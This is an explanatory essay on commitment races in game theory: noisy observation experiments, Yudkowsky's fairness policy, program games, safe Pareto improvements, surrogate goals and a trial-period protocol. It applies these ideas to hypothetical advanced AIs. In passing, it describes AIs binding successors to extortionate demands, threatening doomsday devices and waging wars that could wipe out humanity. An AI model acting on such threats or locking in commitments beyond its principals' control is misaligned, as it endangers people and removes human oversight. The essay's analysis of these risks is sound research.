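The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 has elements of both views. In September, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that the missiles were there, he told his advisers that he should have said the month before that the United States didn't care. His warning had made it harder to do nothing. But he chose a naval blockade over an immediate attack, and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy had committed himself before he knew about the missiles, but he kept several ways out afterwards.

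Snyder, Borghard and Trachtenberg's findings are good evidence against the idea that leaders generally rush to bind themselves. They also fit the worked example, in which agents don't attempt weak commitments if doing so has even a small downside. A leader who makes a rigid threat loses flexibility immediately, and gains little if the other side doubts that the threat is binding.

But these findings don't show that binding threats would be harmless. If audience costs were very large, cautious leaders would avoid risking them, so historians would seldom find a leader who had incurred them. The same record could therefore come from leaders who can't bind themselves firmly or from leaders who can but are afraid to, and only the second kind have resisted the incentive to race.

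## Whether the other side must see a commitment and give way to it

Throwing away the steering wheel helps a driver only if the other driver notices and then swerves. A sceptic can object that an opponent may refuse to look at the commitment, or may look at it and refuse to yield.

### Refusing to look

One reader in the 2019 discussion thought that Kokotajlo had left out communication. A commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, and the other side can avoid learning of it. In Chicken, if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to remove the steering wheel. The reader added that if each driver also had a scanner that beeps when the other car swerves, they would be back in the original game of Chicken, still with no reason to remove their wheels.

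But the original game can still end in a crash, even if neither driver removes the steering wheel. Two blindfolded drivers act on what they expect of each other, and with the payoffs used earlier, a driver does best to go straight if the other is more than 90% likely to swerve. If each driver thinks the other is that likely to swerve, both go straight.

A blindfold also works only if the other driver knows about it. Suppose B will swerve if B sees that A's wheel is gone, but will go straight if blindfolded. If the chance that B can see is above 9/11, or about 82%, A does better to throw away the wheel than to swerve. If A throws it away wrongly believing that B can see, they crash. If A can't tell whether B has looked, B should look, because looking can't change what A does and may prevent a crash.

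Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is much like a commitment. The blindfolded driver has committed to act on prior beliefs, in the hope that the other driver will see this and adapt. Likewise, in acausal bargaining, an agent that declines to simulate another learns nothing about it, but the other can still simulate the agent and be influenced by its commitment. The reader thought that refusing to look gave either side a veto, since the game would take place only if both expected to gain from it. Kokotajlo's point was that refusing to look stops an agent from learning about the other side but doesn't stop the other side from learning about the agent.

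Refusing to see the other side's commitments therefore protects an agent that can do so first and make sure that others know. This gives agents a reason to race to be first, and if both sides refuse to look, as Alice and Bob do when they close their information channels, they may still deadlock.

### What a little noise does

Most observers see a commitment only partially. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) finds that even slight noise in the second player's view of the first player's move eliminates the first-mover advantage. This seems to prove the sceptics right, because the advantage would then require perfect observation, which no real observer has.

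A game from *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) shows how the result arises. A leader moves first and either commits to an aggressive action or holds back. A follower receives a report of the leader's move and then yields or resists. The table gives their payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader commits** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
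| **Leader holds back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the report is always right, the follower yields to a leader who has committed and resists one who has not. The leader therefore commits and gets 4.80 rather than 3.20.

Now suppose that the report is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will commit, the follower will treat any report to the contrary as a mistake and yield regardless of the report. But a leader who knows this will hold back and get 6.40, so the follower's certainty was misplaced. If the follower is instead certain that the leader will hold back, the follower will always resist, and the leader can do no better than to hold back. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those that don't involve chance), and it gives the leader 3.20.

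Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, whose outcome is close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small. In the game above, with 1% noise, the leader commits 99% of the time. The follower always yields to a report of commitment, and yields about 49% of the time to a report that the leader held back. The second kind of report is equally likely to be true or false, so the follower has no reason to prefer yielding or not yielding.

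The leader earns about 4.78 marks on average in this equilibrium, compared with 4.80 when the follower sees perfectly. With 10% noise the leader earns 4.60, and with 25% noise 4.00. Beyond 25% the mixed equilibrium disappears, because the report then influences the follower too little to make committing worthwhile. So the first-mover advantage in this game survives moderate noise if the players reach the mixed equilibrium. More generally, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that, except in games with specially chosen payoffs, at least one outcome that is stable without noise remains approximately stable when the noise is small.

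Bagwell's result is also less damaging to the first mover in Chicken than in the game above. Under a mild condition, a game with noisy observation has exactly the same pure equilibria as the same game with simultaneous moves. The game above has only one, in which the leader holds back. Chicken has two, and in one of them A goes straight and B swerves, so A's favourite outcome is still an equilibrium with noise. In the other, A swerves and B goes straight whatever B sees, treating any report of a missing steering wheel as a mistake. Noise strengthens the case for this second outcome, because without noise B could stick to that plan only by being willing to drive knowingly into a crash.

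### What people did when they saw imperfectly

Huck and Müller tested the two predictions at Humboldt University in Berlin, with 40 students in each of three versions of the game. The report to the follower was accurate 100% of the time in one version, 99% in another and 90% in the third. Leaders hid their choice inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip to decide whether the report on the outside would be true. These students played five rounds, against a different opponent each time. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with reports that were 90% reliable.

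| Reliability of the report | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Leaders in the noisy versions learned to commit, contrary to Bagwell's pure equilibrium, in which they hold back. Followers mostly trusted the report and gave their best response to it. When the report was that the leader had committed, they resisted in only 16 of 212 cases, and the leaders came to rely on this. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and likewise finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

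In the first rounds with 10% noise, however, most leaders held back, so people who are new to a situation may not try to exploit a commitment that others will see unclearly. This is relevant to Kokotajlo's worst cases, in which a few powerful agents meet rarely and have little chance to practise.

Theories of learning don't clearly favour the first mover either. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) compared several processes by which large groups of players might gradually adjust their strategies. With noise, only one process always led to the outcome that favours the leader, and it requires players to know a lot about what everyone else is doing. All the others could end with leaders holding back. In one class of processes, which includes imitation of successful players, this is almost always the long-run result if the groups are large enough (more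 than 100 players in each role with 1% noise). The Berlin sessions were much smaller and lasted ten rounds at most, so they don't rule out a gradual shift towards leaders holding back.

### When looking is costly or uncertain

In theory, commitment loses its value if the follower must pay even a small fee to see the leader's move, just as it does when the follower's view is noisy. A follower who is already certain what the leader has done won't pay to check, and the leader gains nothing by committing if the follower doesn't check. *The Fragility of Commitment* derives this result for many standard games, but also finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational.

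Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain that these results are fragile because they all require a follower who is certain what the leader will do. Real followers are unsure of a leader's preferences, beliefs and good sense, so they have a reason to observe the leader's move, and the leader can therefore gain by committing. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, reaches a compatible result for contests in which the follower can pay to observe the leader's move more precisely. These contests have a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

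Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also give an example in which the follower sees the leader's move either perfectly or not at all, and the leader doesn't know which. Committing gives the leader 7 if the follower yields and 4 if the follower resists. Holding back gives the leader 10 if the follower yields and 6 if the follower resists. If the chance of being seen is two-thirds or less, the only pure equilibrium has the leader holding back. If the chance is three-quarters or more, the leader commits. Between those values, there is no pure equilibrium.

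In these examples, an agent needs roughly a 70% to 80% chance that others will see its commitment, so the race doesn't depend on the idealization of perfect observation. A sceptic has a stronger case where commitments are hard to see, as when a government can't tell which of a rival's private promises are binding.

### Refusing to yield

An agent that would never give in to a commitment doesn't need to avoid learning about one, because the knowledge can't hurt it. This was Yudkowsky's main point in his reply to Kokotajlo. He thinks commitment races occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed.

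Yudkowsky's example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of a sum and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Suppose the sum is $10 and the proposer demands $6. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, so he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. Making the demand earlier or committing to it more firmly doesn't help.

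The same rule covers larger demands, as the table shows. The demander's average is always just below 5.

| Demand | Responder agrees | Demander expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% of the time | 5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 |

When the policy fails to deter someone from demanding 6, it leaves the responder worse off. One in six of these meetings ends with nothing for either side, so the responder gets about 3.3 on average, when it could have had 4 by giving in. If the responder would otherwise always give in, and everyone it meets would then demand 6, the policy makes it better off only if it persuades more than 40% of them to ask for 5 instead. If they would demand 9, the policy has to persuade only more than 10%, because giving in would leave the responder with just 1.

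When conflict is very destructive, rare refusals to give way are enough to remove the advantage of committing. In Chicken, two drivers who toss a coin to decide who swerves each average 0. A driver who has thrown away the steering wheel gets 1 if the other swerves and −10 if not. If the other driver refuses to swerve one time in eleven, the committed driver also averages 0, but the refusing driver's average falls from −1 to about −1.8.

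Yudkowsky's policy is much milder than the punishments in Kokotajlo's original story, since he doesn't go to war with people who demand $6 instead of $5 or look for ways to hurt them. He also distrusts the reasoning that leads to a race. If whoever moves first in logical time gets $9, an agent with less computing power can beat one with more, as in Slepnev's game, and he takes this as a sign that the theory has gone wrong. Kokotajlo's consequentialists can't follow Yudkowsky's policy, because once someone has made the demand, agreeing always has better expected consequences than refusing.

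### Parfit's threat-ignorer

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a more radical form of refusal in 1984. He imagined people who can't hide their dispositions from each other and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Such people would benefit from becoming "threat-fulfillers", who always carry out their threats, even at a loss, because others would believe the threats and give in. Parfit thought the answer was to become a "threat-ignorer", who disregards threats even when doing so is disastrous. Nobody who understood this would threaten such a person.

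Parfit then imagined two people on a desert island. One has a bomb that can destroy the island and uses it to enslave the other. The slave escapes by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. One day the master forgets this and threatens to blow them up unless the slave hands over a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die.

Parfit concluded that acquiring the disposition was rational but acting on it in this case was irrational. Yudkowsky would presumably reject that verdict, because in his decision theory he judges a refusal by the policy it belongs to. For commitment races, though, the accident matters more than the verdict, because it shows that a policy of refusing protects an agent only as long as the other side knows about it and takes it into account. The defender therefore depends on being observed, just as the bully does.

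Parfit also mentions that the master had foolishly failed to threaten to ignore any change in the slave's dispositions. If the master had made that threat, the slave would have caused the explosion by becoming a threat-ignorer. The slave escapes because the slave committed last, in a way the master hadn't prepared for.

### How many have to refuse

Real populations contain some agents who give in and some who don't, and a would-be bully may not know which kind it will meet. Suppose a share *x* always yields and the rest follow Yudkowsky's policy, under which anyone who demands more than 5 gets 4.9 on average. Asking for 5 always gets 5. Demanding 6 gets an average of 6*x* + 4.9(1 − *x*), which is more than 5 if *x* is above about 9%. For a demand of 9, the threshold is only about 2.4%.

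The policy leaves bullies only slightly worse off when they meet someone who follows it, so a few pushovers are enough to make bullying worthwhile. Flat refusal of anything above 5 is a much stronger deterrent. Demanding 6 then does better on average than demanding 5 only if more than 83% of the others yield, and demanding 9 does better only if more than 56% do. But flat refusal also destroys every deal with someone who won't lower their demand, even a demand of 6 that would have left the responder with 4. Agents can choose a policy in between, but the more it deters, the more is lost on average in each remaining clash.

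Some people refuse to give way even when refusing loses them money. In ultimatum experiments, many responders reject low offers and get nothing. In the noiseless version of Huck and Müller's experiment, followers who saw the leader commit resisted 10.4% of the time, although this lost them 1.60 marks. One follower resisted in every round from the second on.

Followers didn't refuse nearly often enough to protect the others. Each refusal lowered the leader's payoff from 4.80 to 1.60, so followers would have had to refuse half the time to make committing no better than holding back. Huck and Müller had chosen payoffs with no equal outcome, which kept concerns about fairness from playing a leading role. Where an equal split is available, more people may refuse to accept less.

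### Policies that expect the other side to adapt

Martín Soto, who has written about the limits of updateless agents, argued that Yudkowsky's policy is appealing because of an assumption that the other player will probably respond to it. The other player can make the same assumption about its opponent. It might check which division its opponent considers fair, then punish the opponent in proportion to how far that division is from its own standard. If Alice insists on 5 each and Bob punishes everyone who won't give him 7, Alice would do better to adopt Bob's standard if she, rather than Bob, is the one who adapts.

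Soto sees a basic trade-off between trying to shape the other agent's incentives, which makes sense if the other is likely to adapt, and adapting to the other, which makes sense if it is likely to stay fixed. The better choice depends on what the agent believed before it learned anything about the other. For example, a young superintelligence that thinks most others are simulating it and responding to what they find has a reason to be stubborn.

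Yudkowsky denied that very intelligent agents would compete in this way to be the more sophisticated player. He expects them to behave so that nobody gains by trying to outsmart them, however sophisticated the attempt, and he regards the result as bad luck for anyone who still tries. Soto granted that a superintelligence could follow such a policy but asked why most of them would. The principle that one shouldn't reward attempts to outsmart others is itself a higher-level idea of fairness, and agents with different starting beliefs may not share it. Both players also lose out, since the one who refuses loses its share too.

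DiGiovanni similarly objects that would-be exploiters may have adopted a rule against backing down. He adds that such agents needn't be foolish, since they may hurt someone at a loss to themselves because of a commitment that looked profitable when they made it. When someone suggested that agents would moderate their demands after learning that others refuse unfair ones, he answered that a committed exploiter could equally expect others to moderate their resistance after learning that it never lowers its demands.

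He thinks the disagreement with Yudkowsky may depend on whether all superintelligent agents will make decisions in the same way and expect each other to. He considers it quite possible that they won't, partly because well-informed people still disagree about what it means to decide well in the standard thought experiments. Agents that succeeded in earlier dealings wouldn't necessarily reason alike in a new situation either, because success favours agents whose known dispositions lead others to treat them well, and such agents can still reason differently from each other.

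These replies show that Yudkowsky's policy can fail, but not that it usually will. DiGiovanni himself expects that agents will rarely commit to hurting others at a loss to themselves, since an agent would probably need extreme values and little to lose before it wanted to. Soto's stubborn agent also takes a large risk if many others are just as stubborn.

### Clashes between agents who aren't bullies

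Yudkowsky's policy responds to the size of a demand, whatever the reason for it. If someone sincerely believes that 6 is their fair share, perhaps because they contributed more, the deal still fails one time in six, even though nobody has tried to exploit anyone. The responder couldn't safely make an exception for sincere beliefs, because everyone would then have a reason to adopt them.

Kokotajlo's two AGIs with different standards of fairness are in this position. In the earlier division of ten units, the first agent claims about 6.7 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, while the second thinks each should get 5. If the second follows Yudkowsky's policy, it agrees to the first agent's claim just under 75% of the time. If the second instead demands 5, the first, which thinks the second deserves about 3.3, agrees just under 67% of the time. This is far better than a war that neither can stop,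 but between a quarter and a third of these meetings would still end without a deal.

The risk shrinks as the standards get closer. A demand for 5.1 made to an agent who thinks 5 is fair fails only about 2% of the time. DiGiovanni points out that equal shares are an obvious choice when the players' positions are identical, but that unequal positions allow several divisions that all seem fair. Agents are likely to disagree most about fairness when their positions are unequal.

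The incentive to bully does depend on an idealized assumption about yielding, but a weaker one than the assumption that everyone is one of Kokotajlo's consequentialists. A bully only has to expect that enough others will yield, and a small minority is enough if the rest resist only mildly. If everyone refused firmly and everyone knew it, nobody would gain by committing first to an unfair demand. But Kokotajlo notes that agents also have an incentive to commit early to their defences, before thinking about what others will do, so that others' demands can't influence their choice. Agents who do this may settle on different ideas of a fair share, and they can then deadlock even if neither expected the other to yield to an unfair demand.

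## Whether conditional commitments and renegotiation remove the danger

Everyday promises usually come with exceptions, as when a builder agrees to finish by June unless the site floods. A sceptic can therefore ask why any capable agent would commit to an unconditional demand for 60% of something. The agent could add "unless I learn that the other side has a better claim", or commit only to a fair procedure and settle the numbers when the two sides meet.

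Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggested a commitment of this kind to Kokotajlo. An agent would commit in advance to settle with each future partner by first agreeing on a model of the world through some fixed protocol, then applying a standard of fair division to it, such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Kokotajlo thought this might be reasonable, but he wanted a stronger reason to think it was safe, because several commitments that had once seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous. He also asked what the agent would do about a partner that was otherwise cooperative but refused to agree on a model.

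Clifton answered with a further exception. The agent would follow the protocol unless its partner gave reasons that convinced a trusted "deliberation module", a part of the agent that examines arguments. Kokotajlo liked the idea, as long as the module didn't reason like a consequentialist. If it did, a partner could announce that it had committed to taking 70%, and the module would treat this as a good reason to concede.

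In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo had already answered the general objection that agents would be smart enough to choose a better commitment. He argued that agents in a race commit before they know enough to find one. Choosing good exceptions to a commitment also takes knowledge, so agents may race to settle their exceptions as well as their demands.

This reply is weaker against exceptions that need no foresight. For example, the exception "unless we both later prefer something else" covers situations that the agent making the commitment never imagined. But if two agents have each claimed 60%, both would prefer a 60–40 split to getting nothing, so one of them could exploit even this exception by refusing to take less than 60%. The safety of an exception therefore depends on what others do once they know about it.

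### Programs that read each other

The standard model of such exceptions is the program game, in which the players submit programs that can read each other. Moshe Tennenholtz gave an influential account of these games in 2004, but *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) traces the basic idea to a 1984 program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The 1984 program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else, because the other's program would then defect.

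In 2010, Adam Kalai and three colleagues proved a general result of this kind, the commitment folk theorem. In a two-player game, conditional commitments can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold them to. In a demand game over ten units, either player can hold the other to nothing by claiming all ten, so the theorem covers a 5–5 split, a 9–1 split, and an outcome in which they take 3 each and waste the other 4.

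So conditional commitments make good outcomes possible but don't determine which one occurs. Suppose Alice's program claims 5 from any program that accepts an even split and 10 from all others. Bob's program claims 7 from any program that leaves him 7 and 10 from all others. Each program would reach a deal with a program that accepted its split, but against each other they claim 20 units together and get nothing.

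DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that research on program games has focused on equilibria and set aside the players' failure to coordinate on one. In their example, Alice and Bob let AI assistants schedule a meeting in one of three slots. The first is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the second 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and the third 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both get nothing.

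A rigid program always names its owner's favourite slot. A flexible program does the same unless it detects that the other program is rigid, in which case it names the other owner's favourite. The table shows the results, with Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob's program is flexible | Bob's program is rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's program is flexible** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Alice's program is rigid** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

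If Alice has to choose between these two programs, she does better with the rigid one if she thinks Bob's is more than 25% likely to be flexible. Bob can reason the same way, and if both choose the rigid program, they never meet. The flexible program's exception is sensible, but it makes rigidity attractive to the other side.

### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar problem in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify the other's commitment. If both commit before either can verify, they are locked into demands that add up to 120%.

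Since these AIs can make conditional commitments, each could promise to lower its demand if it found that the other had made an incompatible demand. The Center warns that this may not help, because a rival that sees the exception can demand more, as Alice could when Bob's program backed down in a clash with hers.

The table shows what an agent that demands 60% gets under different exceptions, assuming that a clash leaves both sides with nothing.

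| What the agent does in a clash | Against a rigid demand for 60% | Against an agent with the same rule | Most that a rival who reads the rule can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands firm | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Drops to 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Drops to 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Dropping to 50% settles the clash only if the other side drops too, because 50% and a rigid 60% still add up to 110%. It also lets a rival that would have settled for 40% hold out for 50%. Dropping to 40% avoids conflict with a rigid rival, but it rewards that rival with the full 60% it demanded.

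Exceptions can still help a lot. Suppose each agent chooses between standing firm at 60% and yielding when necessary, and that two yielding agents would split evenly. Standing firm is then better only if the other agent is less than 20% likely to do so. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent stands firm 20% of the time and they deadlock in 4% of meetings.

Choosing between a rigid rule and a flexible one is the same game as choosing whether to commit, so agents who demand 80% deadlock in 36% of their meetings, as in the earlier example of two agents dividing ten units. Exceptions reduce the danger most when demands are modest, because an agent then loses little by yielding and gains little by standing firm.

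### How a renegotiation program runs

Renegotiation is a more careful version of the exception for things both sides prefer. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' scheme, a player takes the program it would have submitted anyway, called the default, and wraps it in a second program.

1. It checks whether the other program is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it simply runs the default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do to each other.
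3. It looks up the outcome that it would accept in place of that result, which must be at least as good for both sides.
4. If both programs have picked the same replacement, they carry it out. Otherwise they do what the defaults would have done.

In the Center's example, two agents negotiate over which values to give a successor AI. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Without renegotiation, the device goes off. If both renegotiate, they can agree that after a failed negotiation each will try to take control without using the device. They still make their original demands and fail to agree, but the failure is much less destructive.

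This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every party at least as well off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives simulated conflict as another example. The agents bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and honour its result. The Center suggests single combat as a historical precedent, though it expects important differences.

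Renegotiation is harder to exploit than a promise to back down, because the wrapper runs the two defaults against each other, as if neither side had offered to renegotiate. Bob can't get a better deal by choosing a default that yields to ordinary opponents but holds firm against those who renegotiate, because his default is never run against Alice's wrapper.

### Why each player prefers to renegotiate

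A player might still fear that willingness to renegotiate will look like weakness. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this willingness does no harm under two assumptions. First, each player is certain that any program that doesn't end up renegotiating with theirs will respond to it exactly as it would have responded to their default. Second, the player's own default responds to other programs in the same way whether or not they are willing to renegotiate.

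The proof compares Alice's payoffs with and without the wrapper against every program she thinks Bob might use. If Bob's program doesn't renegotiate, Alice's default runs and she gets what she would have got without the wrapper. If Bob's program specifies a different replacement from hers, both defaults run and her payoff is again unchanged. If the two programs specify the same replacement, she gets that instead, and by definition it is no worse for her. She therefore never loses by adding the wrapper, whatever probabilities she assigns to Bob's possible programs.

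This argument is unusually robust because it applies even if Alice and Bob are both badly mistaken about what the other will demand, which is how the clash arises. But it shows only that Alice does at least as well by renegotiating, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also have to assume that when two programs seem equally good to a player, the player picks the one that renegotiates.

The two sides must also pick the same replacement. If Alice's program will replace a clash only with an even split and Bob's only with a 7–3 split, they still clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem for safe Pareto improvements.

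### The floor

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program name a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other's program. If the two sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both sides. They argue that choosing this rule, like choosing a common programming language, creates no conflict between the players, because each can adjust its set to offset any bias in the rule.

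Their main theorem establishes how much this secures for each player. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes any player better off without making another worse off. A player's floor is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In a dispute over a fixed prize, the floor is what the player would get by conceding everything.

Suppose Alice expands the set of outcomes she will accept to include those that raise Bob to his floor and no higher. If Bob's program rejects all the new outcomes, nothing changes. If it accepts some, both players do at least as well as before. Alice therefore loses nothing by adding them, provided that Bob's program doesn't respond by withdrawing outcomes she would have preferred. If Bob expands his set in the same way, the two sets must overlap, and each player gets at least their floor.

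Alice may not want to go further, because if she also accepted an even split, Bob would have a reason to stop accepting outcomes that favour her more. Offers limited to the floor don't create this incentive, because they give him no more than total surrender would.

How much protection the floor gives depends on the game, as the next table shows. In the third and fourth rows, the players can divide a pie of ten units in any way. In the last row, they cannot divide it more unevenly than 8–2.

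| Dispute | Each gets in a clash | Each player's floor |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | −10 | −1 |
| Pie of 10, lost in a clash | 0 | 0 |
| Pie of 10, and a war that costs each side 6 more | −6 | 0 |
| Pie of 10, no split beyond 8–2 | 0 | 2 |

In the plain pie game, each agent's guaranteed floor is zero, because Bob gets nothing in the efficient outcome where Alice takes all ten units, and Alice gets nothing in the one where Bob takes them. If a clash also means a war in which each side loses 6 units, renegotiation prevents that loss, but the pie may still go to waste. Renegotiation rules out conflict that leaves an agent worse off than complete surrender, including the all-out wars in Kokotajlo's story, which are the main reason for worrying about commitment races.

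DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiating repeatedly doesn't guarantee players anything above their floors, even if every round must bring a further improvement. For any margin, however small, they construct beliefs that satisfy their assumptions and leave both players within that margin of their floors.

The construction relies on each player expecting the other to concede nearly everything by the last round. Suppose Alice and Bob renegotiate the plain pie over ten rounds. Alice thinks Bob will let her have more in each round until she has almost all of it, so she raises his share by only 0.01 units at a time to keep the process going. Bob expects the same of her and raises her share just as slowly. Both gain in every round, but after ten rounds each has only 0.1 units and the remaining 9.8 units are wasted.

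These beliefs are extreme, and the proof doesn't show that they are likely. Agents with more moderate expectations may well agree on an even split. But renegotiation alone can't ensure this, because agents who disagree about who should concede can also disagree about which replacement to accept.

### Counting on the safety net

Agents that expect to renegotiate may also make bolder initial demands. In the ten-unit example, suppose renegotiation gives each agent 2 after a clash, which is the floor if 8–2 and 5–5 are the only divisions available.

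If the agents still committed 60% of the time, each would expect 3.92 instead of 3.2. But a clash is now no worse than giving way, so, as with milder punishments, neither has a reason not to commit. Both commit and get 2 each. This is consistent with the theorem, because each agent is still certain to get its floor.

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It has identified two conditions that agents might impose on each other before agreeing to a safe Pareto improvement.

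- Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part in the scheme.
- Under foreknowledge independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

The agents in the ten-unit example can meet participation independence and still end up with 2 each, because their defaults demand 8 from everyone, whether or not the other side renegotiates. They fail foreknowledge independence, because they would have held back more often if they had known that nothing would soften a clash. The Center doesn't yet know whether agents need to insist on foreknowledge independence. Checking for it could be difficult, since it depends on what an agent would have chosen with different beliefs.

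Lukas Finnveden found a related flaw in the proposal for guaranteeing the floor. A program that extends its set in this way offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses the same general kind of program, however aggressively that counterpart renegotiates, so the counterpart has little to lose by becoming more aggressive. The Center thinks an agent could avoid this by offering the fallback only to counterparts that don't toughen their terms in response, but it hasn't yet confirmed formally that this works.

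Neither the flaw nor the moral hazard brings back the worst conflicts if the fallback itself holds.

### What could rule renegotiation out

The results assume that the players can read each other's programs exactly, know each other's payoffs and all agree to take part. Real conditional commitments are cruder. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention climate bills that would bind a country only if other countries passed matching bills, and smart contracts, blockchain programs that carry out transactions automatically. Both let parties respond to each other's terms, but they don't reveal how a government would have bargained in other circumstances.

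The players in the model also choose their programs independently. A player that announces its program early may influence the other player's choice, and its willingness to renegotiate may reveal something about its situation. Based on its unpublished work, the Center says the core argument doesn't seem to depend on independent choice, but that this needs to be checked more precisely.

The assumption about beliefs could fail if agents judge each other by rough signs. An agent that fears manipulation might refuse to study its rival's program in detail and check only whether the rival uses safe Pareto improvements. It might then bargain harder against any rival that does. Alice could then lose by adding the wrapper, even though her default had not changed.

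Early commitments could also make renegotiation impossible. Kokotajlo's two AGIs might have avoided war by adding a renegotiation clause to their rules about bullying. But if they had bound themselves never to accept a substitute for punishment, discovering safe Pareto improvements later wouldn't have helped them. Developers could cause a similar problem by accident. The Center imagines a company that, for good safety reasons, forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve even a change that made further conflict less harmful.

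The change the Center has in mind is a surrogate goal, which an agent gives its successor so that others will threaten that goal instead of the original one. For example, the successor might mind the destruction of some worthless object slightly more than it minds harm to what its maker really values. A threatener could then pressure the successor by threatening the object, and nobody would lose much if the threatener carried out the threat. This works only if the successor is as ready to concede to threats against the object as it would have been to threats of real harm.

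Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands after adopting the goal still has something to lose from threats against it, which discourages excessive demands. It has less reason for restraint if it sets its demands first, knowing that the surrogate will absorb the threats. Agents are therefore under pressure to commit early even to this remedy. The Center adds that an agent that commits too late could lose the chance to arrange safe Pareto improvements, if moving second makes them harder to arrange.

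The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, which seems a fair reading of the theory. An agent can adopt a renegotiation clause without foreseeing every dispute, which weakens Kokotajlo's point about hasty commitments. But the agent has to think of the clause before it commits, and the clause has no effect unless the other side has included one too.

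### A trial period before commitments bind

Other proposals try to make near-simultaneous commitments less dangerous without requiring agents to read each other's programs. In a protocol called Boomerang, agents register their commitments with a trusted system that timestamps them, such as a blockchain or an international body. An agent can withdraw its commitment during a trial period of fixed length, after which the commitment becomes binding.

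Before its trial period ends, each agent submits a final decision in coded form, so that others can't read it until the commitment is due to bind. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages agents from revealing their decisions to gain an advantage. An agent may make its decision depend on another's only if the other's trial period ends first.

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken, with three minutes until they would collide, and commitments bind only after a one-minute trial period. Alice commits to going straight after one second. Bob hasn't seen this and does the same a second later. In the ordinary game they would crash, but here Alice's commitment is due to bind one second before Bob's. Bob can submit the decision "If Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine", and Alice can safely keep hers. In the protocol's example, Alice gets 10 and Bob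 gets −20 for driving into a shrubbery, whereas a crash would have given each −100.

A further rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later commitment by Bob, if he allows it. Bob could offer to stop his car, admit defeat in public and pay her 1 if she withdraws. Alice would then get 11 and Bob −1, so both would do better than if he had swerved.

One critic objected that Alice would prefer an irrevocable commitment to one that Bob could talk her out of. A defender replied that Bob can't make her withdraw. She knows he can still back down after her commitment binds, so she has no reason to give up her advantage. The power to withdraw mainly helps Bob, who committed only because he hadn't yet seen what Alice had done.

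The defender's answer works if nobody can bind themselves outside the protocol. Suppose Bob sees Alice's provisional commitment after thirty seconds and throws his steering wheel out of the window where she can see it. She then has to withdraw before her minute is up, and he gets 10 instead of −20. The trial period that protects two agents who commit at almost the same moment also gives a later agent time to make a binding commitment first. The protocol's author recognizes that outside commitments have to be harder to make or less credible than registered ones, and considers this the most difficult part of the proposal. An agent might also pay a go-between to submit its decision, making the decision credible before the trial period ends.

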